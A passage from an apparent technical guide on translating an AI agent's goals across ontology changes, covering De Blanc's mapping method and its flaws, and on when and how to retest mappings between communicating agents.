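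The method can even reverse the goal. If the agent has no flow sensor and its only action, turning the handle, switches the valve between its two states, then a map that sends "high flow" to "closed" and "low flow" to "open" fits exactly as well as the correct one. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states, so nothing in the method rules out the swap. A person who checked the translated goal on a single known case would catch the error.

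De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. It can sense either end, so the two ends are easy to tell apart. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the right-hand ends, so the goal carried over correctly, and it split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The search also found several worse solutions. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large ontologies. The method also assumes that both models have finitely many states and the same sensors and actions.

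### When to test again

We should test a mapping again in any of these cases:

- Either agent gets new weights, new standing instructions, or a new version of its schema or ontology.
- Someone changes a correspondence or combines the alignment with another one. A change to a hub affects every link.
- The agents start to handle new kinds of cases, like the passport applications in the example of the ministries.
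- The receiver's behaviour shifts without an obvious cause, for example if it starts to treat 35% of tickets as urgent instead of 20%.
- A fixed period has passed, in case a hosted agent has changed without notice.

The new test should use the same method as the original test, such as a reasoner for an ontology alignment, or shared cases for a word like "urgent". Logical tests can take little enough computation to run after every change, since Rovai's whole search needed only about 35 calls to the reasoner.

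Shared cases can miss a small change. If an update alters an agent's verdict on 3% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. If the update alters only 1%, the chance falls to 63%. Extra cases of rare terms like "suspected fraud" also help detect small changes.
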